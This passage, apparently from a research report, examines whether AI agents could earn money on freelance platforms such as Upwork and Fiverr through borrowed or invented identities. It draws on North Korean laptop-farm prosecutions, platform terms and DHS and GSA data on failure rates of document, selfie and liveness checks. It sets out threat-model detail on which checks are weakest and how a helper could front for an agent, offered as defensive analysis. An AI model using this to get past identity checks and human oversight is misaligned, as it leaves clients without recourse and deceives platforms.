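*s* / (1 − *p*) ≥ 1, or *p* ≥ 1 − *s*.

A helper who gets a 10% share has a financial reason to stay honest only if the chance of another job is at least 90% each time. That favours an agent with steady work over one trying to collect its first $450. The calculation ignores conscience, fear of arrest and the chance of finding a better partner. One of Didenko's customers was unhappy with Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia and had him send the computer to Chapman's in Arizona, so some buyers evidently had a choice of supplier.

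The workers also had somewhere to send the money. Didenko made 175 payments to accounts based in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. An AI agent has no bank account of its own, so it would have to leave the money with its helper or have the helper convert it into cryptocurrency, and either way the helper would fully control the payout for a while.

Finally, the helper must accept some legal risk. Knoot went to prison for 18 months over a scheme that paid him $15,100. The FBI says recruiters target people under financial stress, who may accept such terms or not understand them. Lending an account to an agent that designs logos would probably seem much less serious than helping to fund a weapons programme, and might carry a smaller penalty. If so, agents could find more willing helpers than North Korea did.

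### How the schemes came to light

The Justice Department says little about how investigators first learned of each scheme, but it says more about what they found, much of which was physical. FBI agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023. The laptop that moved from Didenko's farm to hers showed that the two operations were connected. A search of Knoot's home in August 2023 ended his part after about 13 months. None of the department's announcements credits a freelance platform's identity check with exposing a scheme.

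An AI agent on a borrowed freelance account might leave no laptop in anyone's home, so the evidence would mostly be data that the platform holds. The US State Department, Treasury Department and FBI listed warning signs such as accounts that stay logged in for a day or more, several accounts used from one internet address, the same wording in bids from different sellers, and many bids but very few jobs.

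An agent could easily show some of these signs, so one borrowed name may not be enough to get it past the checks. But an honest seller with a supervised agent might show them too. If platforms let more sellers connect agents to their accounts, as Upwork has begun to do in a trial, tireless activity and standard wording will become weaker evidence that an account is borrowed.

The same guidance advised employers to be suspicious of a worker who asked to continue under another name after a platform had closed their account. So platforms did catch some of these sellers, though some of them came back.

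### Why the success rate is unknown

The table includes only schemes that the authorities eventually found. Several had lasted a long time by then. The Wangs' ran from about 2021 until October 2024, and the one in the Ohio indictment allegedly began in 2019 and continued into 2025. Borrowed identities can therefore work for years, but we can't tell from these cases how often they do.

Court records don't establish how often the checks fail, because prosecutors rarely hear about sellers who gave up at the selfie check. If 100 sellers on borrowed identities got paid, the failure rate could be 50% (of 200 who tried) or 1% (of 10,000), and the court records could look the same. Dividing Didenko's 40 companies by his 871 identities gives about 5%, but this is unreliable as a failure rate because one identity can serve several companies, and some of the 871 may never have been used to apply for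 anything.

Undetected successes are missing as well, and there may be many of them. The prosecuted schemes in the table earned roughly $18 million in total over several years. That is about 3% of the up to $600 million that about 4,000 North Korean workers in the United States and Europe earn in a single year, according to a United Nations estimate reported by The Record. The estimate is an upper limit and includes Europe, but most of the money still seems to come from schemes that no American court has dealt with.

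CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on such groups, thinks these are a small part of the total. CrowdStrike sells protection against these threats, so it has some reason to favor a large estimate, but Meyers also says that the number of laptop farms is hard to know.

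A platform could get a better answer by closely investigating a random sample of its verified sellers. More prosecutions would reveal more sellers who got past the checks, but not how many the checks had turned away.

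## The view that the rules allow AI work but hold a person responsible

A third view is that the large freelance marketplaces mostly don't mind whether a person or a machine builds a client's website, whereas the arguments about forged and borrowed identities assume that platforms want to keep AI sellers out. The marketplaces forbid false names, shared accounts and programs that operate their sites without permission, and they hold the account holder responsible for whatever the client receives. On this view, the identity check is there to find a person whom the platform can suspend and the client can pursue, and an AI agent with such a person behind it is just one of that person's tools.

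This view concerns what sellers are allowed to do, so it can be true whether or not the checks work. If it is right, the platforms' terms should be strict about names and accounts and relaxed about machine-made work. Upwork's terms fit this well and Fiverr's fit it partly, but Amazon Mechanical Turk had the opposite rule.

### Mechanical Turk's ban on machine-made work

Workers who joined Amazon Mechanical Turk promised to use their "human intelligence and independent judgment" and not to let robots, scripts or other automated methods take their place. They also promised not to let any other person or entity do tasks through their account. So a worker who used an AI agent to label photographs broke the contract, even if the account was in the worker's real name and the labels were correct.

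Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* allowed scripts that helped workers search for and preview tasks, as long as the scripts didn't collect data from the site, overload it or replace the worker's judgement. But a worker who used a bot to complete the tasks could lose their account and the money in it.

The rule makes sense given what Amazon was selling. It called the jobs Human Intelligence Tasks and described the site as a marketplace for human judgement. A researcher who pays a hundred people to answer a questionnaire wants to know what people think, and a hundred answers from a language model are useless for that. Someone who orders a website for $500, by contrast, mostly cares about the finished site rather than who or what built it.

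An identity check could do little to enforce this rule, because the worker was the person named on the account. Amazon had to look at the work instead. An older Amazon Mechanical Turk post, *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, describes regular analysis of how workers completed their tasks and investigations of accounts that other users reported. Amazon conceded that it couldn't identify every bad actor on the first day.

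Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, with a notice that existing users would not be affected. It closed the site permanently on 30 September. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) cover the deadlines for final payments and refunds, and the loss of Mechanical Turk workers to two of Amazon's other data-labelling services. They don't give a reason for the closure, and the announcement doesn't show that AI had made the workers unnecessary or that bots had ruined the answers.

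### Upwork's rules on bots and on AI work

Upwork's policy is nearly the reverse of Mechanical Turk's. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* defines a bot as any script, program, browser extension or outside service that automatically sends requests to Upwork, collects data there, or acts faster or more often than a human could. Using a tool that refreshes the job list on a timer or watches for new jobs can get a seller's account flagged. Watching for new jobs is close to the kind of help Amazon allowed its workers to have.

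Upwork makes no exceptions to its automation rules for productivity tools, even when their makers advertise them as designed for Upwork. A seller who wants to automate a task has to request an API key, a credential that lets a program use the site through an approved channel. Upwork reviews the seller's account and the intended use before granting a key. Even with a key, the seller may not send spam proposals or scrape data.

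But a model that builds an entire website on the seller's own computer sends no requests to Upwork, so this rule doesn't apply to it. The rules on the work itself are much looser. Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) says sellers may use any tools, including generative AI, unless the client expressly restricts them.

Upwork tightened its rules on AI-generated work in September 2025. *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025), a record kept by Eurofound, the European Union's research agency on working life, describes a new rule that sellers must not pass off AI-generated content as their own original work. The rule applies particularly where the client has banned AI in the contract or the content infringes someone else's rights. The word "particularly" leaves some doubt about the most common case, in which neither the contract nor the seller mentions AI. A client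 who wanted a working website may not feel deceived to learn that a model wrote the code, but a client who commissioned a personal essay probably would.

Upwork could hardly ban AI from the hiring process, because it provides an AI assistant for it. Since July 2025 the assistant, Uma, has drafted proposals for sellers and reviewed proposals for clients, so on some jobs AI may both write and review a proposal before anyone reads it.

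The account rules are stricter. Upwork allows each user one account and tells them that "You - and you alone" may use it and submit work. Sellers can't subcontract hourly work unless they belong to an agency on the site. According to a 2024 summary of its rules, Upwork allowed subcontracting on fixed-price contracts. If that still holds, the seller of the $500 website could hand the job to another programmer and remain responsible for the result. Giving the job to software seems a smaller step, especially since software can't be a party to a subcontract.

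### Fiverr's stricter wording

Fiverr has recently moved closer to Mechanical Turk's position. The May 2026 version of its *Community Standards* required sellers who used AI to hold the necessary rights, follow the AI tool's terms and customise the work for each order. It also required clients who didn't want AI used to say so.

By August Fiverr had rewritten the section. Its *Our Community Standards* now allow AI tools to assist sellers but add, in wording very similar to Amazon's, that "they are not a substitute for the freelancer's own skill, effort and judgment". Sellers must refine AI output to suit the client, must not deliver it in generic or unmodified form, and are fully accountable for any errors, including those made by AI. Misrepresenting the use of AI is also a breach. The section no longer includes the sentence that left it to clients to ask for AI-free work.

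Under Fiverr's written rules, a seller can't simply forward a client's request to an AI agent and send back the output, even if it is excellent. Upwork's rules arguably allow this if the client hasn't restricted AI and the seller doesn't claim to have made the work unaided.

In practice the difference may be small. A client can see that a logo is generic, but not whether the seller spent an hour improving it or approved it in thirty seconds. Fiverr's penalty for failing its AI quality standards is to cancel the order and refund the client, which depends on someone being unhappy with the result. Clients would have little reason to complain about a seller whose agent reliably does good work.

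Fiverr also has a rule for workers who can't make their own contracts. Users must be at least 18, but those aged 13 to 17 may use a parent's or guardian's account. If a child provides the main service, such as a voice-over, the parent must hold the account and state plainly in the Gig that a child is doing the work. Fiverr wrote this rule for children, who unlike AI agents have their own legal identities. But it is a working example of an arrangement in which one party does the job, another makes the contract, and the client knows about both.

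The main rules compare as follows.

| | Mechanical Turk, before it closed | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made work | Banned in place of human judgement | Allowed unless the client restricts it; no passing it off as the seller's own | Allowed as assistance; no generic or unmodified output |
| Programs that operate the site | Allowed for finding and previewing tasks | Banned outside approved channels | No mass messages, scraping or unauthorised access |
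| Accounts | One each, for the holder's use only | One each, for the holder's use only | One each; no opening one for somebody else |
| Responsibility | The worker, for everything done under the account | The seller, including for a connected agent | The seller, including for AI errors |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the account and possibly its balance | Permanent block | Permanent suspension |

Two marketplaces are a small sample for the claim that "most platforms" accept machine-made work. Toptal contracts with sellers itself and tests them in live interviews, so its clients are paying for a particular person's ability. They would have more reason to object to a substitute.

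### Upwork's MCP server

Upwork now offers AI agents an approved way to connect to its platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server, the outside service's end of the connection, gives the AI tool a list of available actions and carries out the ones the tool requests.

Peter Sanborn, Upwork's chief business officer, said the company had noticed AI agents trying to log in for users who wanted to hire someone. Under the bot rule, Upwork would presumably have had to treat these customers' agents as unauthorised automation. It began a trial of the server for invited users on 30 June 2026. On 10 August, Upwork (2026) announced that the server was open to every client and freelancer at no extra cost, through Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and any other product that supports the standard.

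The terms of the trial divided an agent's actions into three groups, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) of 1 July:

- An agent could read without asking, for example to search for jobs or look at profiles.
- It could prepare a proposal, message or job post, which the user had to confirm before it went out.
- It could not sign a contract or move money. The user had to log in to Upwork and do that there.

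ConductAtlas' summaries are automated, and two of them conflict on the middle group. The summary in *AI Agent Compliance with Laws* describes agents drafting proposals and messages "without per-action confirmation". Both could be true if agents can draft freely and need permission only to send the drafts.

Upwork's instructions for using the server with Claude support that reading. Upwork tells users that Claude prepares most actions as drafts for them to approve before it sends or publishes anything. Users must finish these steps on Upwork's website: accepting an offer, funding or approving a milestone payment, and changing the weekly limit on hours.

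So a seller could now use an agent for most of the $500 website job:

1. The agent searches the marketplace, finds the job and drafts a proposal. It shows the cost in Connects, and the seller confirms.
2. The client replies. (On a proposal, the client has to write first.) The agent drafts the answers, and the seller confirms each one.
3. The client makes an offer. The agent can go through the terms with the seller, who has to accept on Upwork's website.
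4. The client puts the $500 into escrow, also on the website.
5. The agent builds the site and submits it with a note and the files, presumably after another confirmation.
6. The client approves the payment on the website, or lets the 14-day review period run out.
7. The seller withdraws the money. Upwork doesn't list withdrawals among the things that Claude can do.

The seller therefore has to visit Upwork's website twice, to accept the offer and to collect the money. Everything else can happen in a conversation with the agent, in which the seller might only say "yes".

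Accepting an offer is a more secure form of approval than confirming a draft. Upwork can check the login itself when a seller accepts an offer, but the seller confirms a draft inside an AI tool run by another company, so Upwork has to rely on that tool to request confirmation and wait for it. The trial terms seem to have covered cases where this failed. According to ConductAtlas, users were responsible for a drafted action even if it went ahead without their confirmation, and they were still charged the Connects for a proposal sent that way.

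Responsibility in the trial fell almost entirely on the user. Participants answered for everything a connected agent did, as if they had done it themselves. They also owned what it produced as if they had written it, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) of 8 July, which covers a renumbered version of the terms. The terms capped Upwork's total liability to the user at $10, according to ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta user liability capped at $10*. If a fault in the connection had cost a seller a $450 payout, Upwork would have owed at most $10.

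The trial terms also required a standard label on any proposal, message, job post or invitation that an agent had written and another user would see, and barred users from removing or hiding it. This rule seems sensible, since clients would learn about the agent before paying anything. However, neither Upwork's August announcement nor its instructions for Claude mention a label, so it is unclear whether the requirement continued after the trial. Clients also could not learn from a label on messages who built the website.

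### What happens to sellers who break the rules

Upwork's main responses to a breach are to explain the rule and leave the account active, to restrict the account until the seller fixes the problem, and to block it permanently. The choice depends on how serious the breach is and whether the seller has broken the rule before. Unapproved automation can lead to any of the three.

A restricted seller can finish current work but can't send proposals or start new contracts. Upwork (2026) adds in its transparency report for 2025 that restrictions generally stop payments too. If Upwork blocks a seller, it cancels their contracts and closes any new account they open. If it suspects fraud, it can stop a seller from logging in or withdrawing money until they verify their identity, so breaking the bot rule could trigger the identity check that an agent has the most reason to avoid.

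In 2025 Upwork introduced automatic detection of unauthorised bots and added more captchas at sign-in. It also relies on reports from users, and it acted on about a third of the 240,800 they made that year. The reasons users can choose from when they report a profile include "Person in the profile is not the person working on Upwork".

This system is much better suited to catching automated access than machine-made work. Upwork can count how often an account loads a page, but it can't see whether a person or a machine writes the code on the seller's computer, and in most cases it has no rule against a machine writing it. The detection also catches people who aren't using an agent. Upwork warns that ordinary browser extensions can trigger a suspension, and that using the same tool again will trigger another.

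Fiverr may permanently suspend accounts that represent a fake identity, and it forbids using AI-generated images or video to create or verify an account under somebody else's identity. It also tells users not to share personal details that would let another person open an account in their name. A seller who lends their identity to an AI agent's operator is therefore breaking the rules too, even if the agent does honest work.

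### Approving without reading

One objection is that a person who approves everything unread isn't checking anything. An agent might draft forty proposals in a morning, and the seller may well stop reading after the first ten, but Upwork would still have a confirmation for each. One customer quoted in its August announcement praised this step because it gave him speed "without giving up control", though he has control only if he reads what he confirms.

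Nothing in the terms appears to require the seller to read anything. What they do is give the seller a reason to. Suppose that reading a piece of work costs the seller *c*, that there is a chance *q* that reading would catch a serious fault, and that the fault would otherwise cost the seller *L*. A seller who cares only about money will read if

*q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading the work takes ten minutes, worth $5, and catches a serious fault 1% of the time. A new seller with no reputation would lose little beyond the $450 payout if a fault got through, so reading would save $4.50 on average, which is less than the time is worth. An established seller who also expected to earn another $10,000 through the account would save $104.50 on average, so reading would be worthwhile every time.

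Making the account holder responsible works reasonably well on sellers with something to lose, but badly on people who can abandon a new account without losing much. Upwork lowers the stakes further by starting with a warning for lesser breaches. But its connection to Claude shows clients mainly sellers with good feedback and a Job Success Score of at least 90%, which gives sellers with a good record more reason to protect it.

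Better models weaken the seller's incentive to read the work. If serious faults become ten times rarer, reading a piece saves the established seller only $10.45, so even that seller would stop reading pieces that take more than about 21 minutes. This would be rational, and most clients would be better off because they would get better work. But the person behind the account would gradually become someone who takes the blame for decisions they did not make.

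A defender of the view could accept all this and say that taking the blame is enough. The head of a web design firm doesn't read every line the staff write, and clients still hire the firm because it will fix mistakes or pay for them. This seems right to me for a $500 website. The client's main protection is the money in escrow, which they can ask for back whether or not the seller looked at the work.

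The defence is weaker when the damage could exceed the fee. If the agent leaves a security hole in an online shop and somebody steals the customers' card details, the loss might be a thousand times the fee, and an individual seller may be unable to pay it. Verifying the seller's identity only lets the client know whom to sue, while a careful check of the agent's work might have prevented the damage.

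### Supervised, borrowed and unaided agents under the terms

A supervised agent is in the strongest position. On Upwork, its owner may connect it through the MCP server and use it to do the work, subject to the client's wishes and the rule against passing off. On Fiverr, the owner has to add some skill and judgement. The identity check doesn't prevent either arrangement, because the account holder is a real person who passes it honestly. Neither company claims that the check is meant to keep machine-made work off the platform, and it doesn't do so here.

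An AI agent that sells under a borrowed identity breaks the rules on both sites, as would a human seller who did the same, such as one of the North Korean workers, because the account is in someone else's name.

The boundary between these two cases is not always clear. A woman might open an Upwork account in her own name, pass every check, connect an agent and confirm whatever it drafts. She might keep 10% of the earnings and let the agent decide how to spend the rest. If another person runs the agent, she has let someone else use her account, which Upwork forbids. If nobody else runs it, it is hard to say which rule she has broken, because the account is hers, the connection is an approved one, and she answers for the results.

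Upwork's rules govern whose account it is and who is responsible for it, but they don't appear to cover who makes the decisions or who benefits from the money. Upwork could therefore be unable to distinguish a person working for an AI agent from a person using one. This matters for the argument about borrowed identities, because an agent looking for one willing person might not need that person to break any rule.

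Upwork's terms give an AI agent acting without a person no legitimate way to sell. Every MCP connection runs through an authenticated account, and a program cannot legally agree to an account's conditions. An agent that joined under an invented name would be breaking the identity rules from the start, which would entitle Upwork to freeze its earnings. But the penalties that deter human sellers would mostly have no effect, because the agent has no reputation outside the account and no savings for a court to award. The most it can lose is the money still on the platform. If the agent somehow withdrew the $450 and the client then found a fault in the website, the client would have nobody to hold responsible.

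## What document, selfie and video checks can and cannot detect

Upwork must detect an invented name before it can freeze the seller's earnings. It uses software for much of this work, and most of its identity checks finish within minutes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls the procedure remote identity proofing. People show their face and a government document to a webcam or phone to prove that they are who they say they are.

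The software can check whether the document looks genuine, whether a living person is in front of the camera, and whether that person's face matches the photo on the document. An AI agent acting alone would have to fake all three, but a person willing to help it could pass with their own document and face.

### The steps of a remote check

The seller photographs the document and then takes a selfie, usually with a phone. A clear picture doesn't verify the seller's identity, but the later checks can fail without one. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial identity checks in two rounds of trials at a site in Maryland. In the first round, 55% of the errors in matching selfies to documents occurred when the software tried to extract the face from the document, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

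Next, the software typically compares the document's layout, lettering and security features with genuine examples, and checks that the printed details agree with any coded ones. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), a draft standard from an industry body, distinguishes a counterfeit, made by someone outside the issuing authority, from a genuine document that someone has altered. It uses "document liveness" to mean that the original physical document is present, rather than a picture of one.

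A document can pass a check by looking like one the government would issue, even if the government has no record of it. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) suggests that checks would improve if the software could consult an authoritative source, such as the licensing office's driving licence records. Only some places offer that service.

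Many passports and some identity cards also contain a chip with the holder's details and photo. The issuing state signs this data digitally, so a phone that reads the chip can detect any later change to it. This check gives much stronger evidence than a photograph of the document, but a stolen passport's chip will still pass it. Neither Upwork's nor Fiverr's instructions mention reading a chip.

A government can also issue a document with a misleading photo. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) deals with photos that blend two people's faces, so that one person can apply for the document and the other can use it. Such a document would pass both the authenticity check and the chip check because it is official. The paper's countermeasure compares the document photo with a trusted live image and looks for signs of blending. An AI agent has no face to blend, so this is mostly a problem with human impostors.

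A liveness check then tests whether the selfie comes from a living person who is present at that moment, but it cannot establish who that person is. Engineers call it presentation attack detection, because it looks for a printed photo, a screen or a mask presented to the camera. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active systems, which ask the user to do something such as blink or turn their head, from passive ones, which analyse a picture or video the user has already taken.

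The face comparison checks whether the selfie shows the person pictured on the document. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, scores how similar the two sets are, and accepts the pair if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine holders. On good pictures, modern software can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while accepting fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). A match links the person to the document but doesn't show whether that person does the work.

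The platform may also check whether the same face or document already belongs to another account. This could catch somebody who lends their face to ten sellers, but would miss anyone who does so for only one. Searching faces also produces false alarms. With a false match rate of one in a million and a million existing sellers, each new applicant would match one stranger on average, so the platform would need a stricter threshold than it uses to compare a selfie with a single document.

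Finally, a person may look at the cases that the software can't settle. Edakoth and colleagues showed twelve pairs of photographs to each of 801 volunteers who had no training in comparing faces. Nine pairs showed different people whom commercial software had found very similar, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs showing different people at the lowest of the software's three security settings and 21% at the highest. A strict setting leaves fewer false matches for people to review, but the ones that remain are harder to spot.

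The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true pairs. If a platform's reviewers did the same, they would reject a third of the honest sellers whose pictures they examined. But the mix of nine false pairs to three true ones may have made the volunteers too suspicious, and trained examiners would probably do better.

### How Upwork, Fiverr and Mechanical Turk check sellers

A seller may face only some parts of Upwork's verification procedure. *How to verify your identity with a government ID* asks for an unedited colour image showing all four corners of the document. If the automatic check is inconclusive, Upwork's staff review the information, which typically takes three to five business days. Upwork may also ask the seller to enter a code sent to their phone, which shows that they control the number but not that it is in their name.

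Upwork also requires some sellers to prove their address with a bill or bank statement less than six months old, and it may arrange a live video call (*How to verify your identity with a government ID and proof*). The call lets an employee ask questions and watch the seller respond, which is harder to fake than a single picture. A person helping an AI seller would probably struggle only if the employee asked about the work.

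According to Fiverr's *Verify your identity*, software from an outside company checks that one picture shows an official document and that the selfie is authentic, then compares the two. Sellers must photograph the original document with their phone and can't use a saved image or a screenshot. Fiverr keeps the pictures for 30 days. After that, it keeps the seller's name and date of birth and a hash of the document number, a code that would let it recognise the same number again without storing it. Fiverr could use the hash to find one document on two accounts, but it doesn't say that it does.

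Fiverr tells clients that it "cannot guarantee" that verified sellers "are who they claim to be".

Amazon Mechanical Turk relied more on records and behaviour. In early 2020, it said that every American worker completed a tax interview and that Amazon individually reviewed official identification. It used phone verification to help keep each account unique, and compared network locations and device details with where workers claimed to be. It also periodically audited accounts for false, reused or cloned identities, and worked with other companies to shut down websites where people traded accounts. The description doesn't mention a selfie. Amazon planned to extend identity validation to all its international workers that year, so some of them had presumably not been validated before.

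### Two kinds of error

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of fakes it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of honest people it rejects. A low rate for one does not mean the other is low, because a platform could stop every fake by rejecting everyone.

Suppose 100,000 people apply to sell on a platform and 500 of them are false. The check lets through 10% of the fakes and fails 5% of the honest people. It then catches 450 fakes and misses 50, and it turns away

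0.05 × 99,500 = 4,975 honest sellers.

Only about one in twelve of the 5,425 applicants who fail is a fake, so a platform that banned everyone who failed would exclude about eleven honest sellers for each fake. A pass is more informative, because fakes make up 0.5% of all applicants but only about 0.05% of those accepted.

This is a good reason to let people try again, and Fiverr typically allows five attempts. If every attempt were independent, almost every honest seller would get through eventually, but a fake would also have a

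1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

chance of passing at least once, and 205 of the 500 would get in. The real increase is probably much smaller, since software that notices a flaw in a forged card once will often notice it again. An honest seller who failed because of glare can take a better picture.

These rates cover only false documents or faces. Someone who passes the check in their own name and then hands the account to an AI agent would count as a correct acceptance.

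### The DHS trials

In 2025, DHS ran its second round of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which assessed document checks, face comparison and liveness checks separately. DHS kept the participating companies anonymous, though some later identified themselves.

The document checkers did worst. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, DHS tested seven systems on real identity cards and on fakes supplied with help from its investigators' laboratory. Five of the seven accepted more fakes than DHS considered tolerable, and four rejected too many real cards. One system rejected only 0.6% of the real cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes.

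Another system rejected more than 97% of the real cards and accepted more than 10% of the fakes. It was therefore at least three times as likely to accept a fake card as a real one, which is worse than random guessing.

The two published descriptions of this trial differ on its size. Biometric Update describes cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Microblink sells document checks and took part in the trial, so it has an interest in how people see the results. It says nearly half the systems performed no better than chance.

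Face comparison systems performed much better. DHS tested 16 of them with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals. But three systems failed to match more than half of the pairs of images of the same person.

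Impostors from the same demographic group as the document's owner were harder to detect, raising the false match rate elevenfold on the median system. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate acceptable. Shufti, one of the better companies, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. At that rate, a stranger with a stolen document is still unlikely to pass, which suggests that face comparison is the most reliable of the three steps.

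The liveness results fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems, but only one of the twelve passive systems, kept successful attacks within the DHS limit. That passive system, from Paravision, took 2.3 seconds, while Idemia Public Security's active system took an average of 23 seconds.

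The table applies some of these rates to the 100,000 applicants described earlier, as if all 500 false applicants attacked the step in question. The last row comes from a separate study of honest users.

| Check | Fakes accepted | Honest people rejected | Fakes that pass, of 500 | Honest people turned away, of 99,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checker with the fewest honest rejections | 13.8% | 0.6% | 69 | 597 |
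| Idemia, active liveness | 3.3% | 4.8% | About 17 | 4,776 |
| Paravision, passive liveness | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | About 9 | Under 500 |
| An anonymous active liveness system | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 5,970 |
| Best complete check in the study by Fatima and colleagues | Not measured | 10.5% | Unknown | About 10,450 |

The zero in the fourth row needs some caution. In the first DHS round, two active and two passive systems also stopped every attack they faced, and the whole liveness trial included more than 1,200 attacks. Even if one system had stopped 1,200 attacks without a miss, its true failure rate could still be about one in 400. Attackers can also try methods that the testers didn't.

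After the first round, DHS recommended that buyers choose document systems with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update reports that the US standards institute, NIST, included this limit in its digital identity guidelines, 800-63-4. A system at that limit would let 50 of the 500 fakes through the document check, as in the illustration.

### Honest people who fail

The best evidence on complete checks comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the American government. It studied whether online checks keep some groups from getting public benefits. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* describes how volunteers used five systems at home to photograph both sides of their identity card and take a selfie.

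Fatima and colleagues analysed the results for 3,991 people who finished the whole set between August 2023 and April 2024. The five systems rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of honest users. One of them rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others. The true rates may be higher because the analysis left out people who gave up partway through, or lower because real users could try again after a failure.

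These rates are much higher than most of the honest rejection rates in the table, partly because errors add up when a person has to pass several steps. If three independent steps each reject 5% of honest people, together they reject

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

Adding checks therefore has a drawback even when it stops more fakes. The study didn't measure how many fakes each of the five systems accepted, so it can't show whether the strictest one accepted the fewest.

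Lighting also affects how often liveness checks reject honest users. Howard and colleagues tested nine passive liveness systems on 634 volunteers, some of whom took pictures in both office light and near darkness. Seven systems kept their worst rejection rate for honest users below 3% in office light, but only one did so in the dark. One system rejected nobody in office light and 66% of people in the dark on an iPhone. When volunteers took automatic selfies without help from staff, which is closer to what a freelancer does at home, four of the nine systems stayed below 3%.

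The DHS document trials and the GSA study used American identity cards, but Upwork accepts documents from many countries, including voter and postal IDs. Software trained mostly on some countries' cards may do worse on others. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity document attacks and how to detect them, cites research on extending detection to cards from countries missing from the software's training data. A seller in a country with unusual documents may therefore be more likely to fail, or to wait for a manual review, than one would expect from the American figures.

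### AI-generated faces and documents

Whether an unaided agent could pass the selfie check depends largely on how well the software detects generated pictures and video, and there is little independent evidence on this. DHS meant its 2025 liveness trial to cover deepfakes and other synthetic media as well as masks and screens, according to SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud*. But Biometric Update reports only a single attack rate for each system, with no separate figure for deepfakes.

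An average can conceal a great deal. Suppose deepfakes made up 5% of the attacks in a trial, and a system missed a third of them while stopping everything else. Its overall rate of missed attacks would be

0.05 × 1/3 = 1.7%,

the same as that of the best passive system. Nothing suggests that this is what happened with Paravision's software, but the overall rate alone doesn't rule it out.

Older tests help even less. NIST (2023) tested passive liveness software on ordinary two-dimensional images, and image generators have improved a lot since then. The study by Howard and colleagues tested only how companies' systems treated honest people, although the companies claimed to detect highly sophisticated attacks.

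Tests of liveness checks usually put masks or screens in front of a camera. They don't measure how often attackers succeed in bypassing the camera and feeding generated video directly to the software. Defences include confirming that the video comes from a real device and giving the user unpredictable instructions, though these instructions help less as generated video becomes able to respond in real time.

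Much of the published evidence on document checks comes from the companies that sell them. Microblink says it trains and tests its software with more than 280,000 AI-generated documents. It also reported good results on IDNet, a set of test documents created by another party, according to Biometric Update's *Microblink aces IDNet identity document verification evaluation*. An outside dataset is better than the company's own, but Microblink ran the test itself. Howard and colleagues also point out that, in their own field, developers can train on public datasets, which makes the scores look better than they would on unseen material.

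RepliBench's mock identity check doesn't measure a model's chances of passing verification on Upwork. To estimate those, somebody would have to test the model's generated selfie and ID on the commercial systems, and then test the model on any later checks, such as the video call.

AI can also make repeated attempts easier. A person with one forged card may give up after a few rejections, but a program could produce new applicants all day. If 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants are false instead of 500, then 500 fakes pass instead of 50 at the same error rates. The platform also rejects more than 9,000 applicants, about half of them honest, and its reviewers have to work out which.

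Platforms can respond by making repeated attempts harder or more expensive. Fiverr limits the number of attempts, makes sellers wait at least six hours after a failure, and charges some new sellers a fee for the check. A fee of a few dollars per attempt would barely deter a fraudster with one good forgery, but it would be expensive for one who expects to fail thousands of times. It would also be an obstacle for honest beginners who haven't earned anything yet.

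## How much a seller can earn before being checked

A platform can spare most honest beginners this trouble by asking for documents only from some sellers, or only once they have started to earn. This is called risk-based verification. Everyone starts with a light check, such as entering a code sent to their phone, and the platform asks for more when a seller's activity or the sums involved pass a threshold, or when a warning sign appears.

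Take the 100,000 applicants from the earlier illustration, 500 of them false, and a document check that misses 10% of fakes and fails 5% of honest people. Suppose the platform now checks only the sellers who show a certain warning sign, and that 60% of the false sellers show it but only 2% of the honest ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Whom the platform checks | Checks | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Honest sellers turned away |
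|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 450 | 50 | 4,975 |
| Only sellers who show the sign | 2,290 | 270 | 230 | About 100 |

The platform misses more than four times as many fakes, but turns away about a fiftieth as many honest people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fake does. Someone who cheats clients costs the platform a lot, while an AI agent that builds decent websites under a borrowed name costs it very little until something goes wrong. A platform that considers only these costs may not look very hard for AI agents.

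Kelly (2025), who runs trust and safety at Upwork, writes in *Building the World's Most Trusted Work Marketplace* that the company scores risk in real time. It uses fixed rules and machine learning to look for signs of malicious behaviour when someone creates an account, posts a job or sends a message. If an account looks suspicious but might be legitimate, Upwork can use an identity check before deciding whether to block it permanently.

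In March 2026 Upwork also partnered with Incognia (2026), which supplies data on users' devices and claims it can locate them to within an apartment. Incognia sells this service, and its announcement contains no results.

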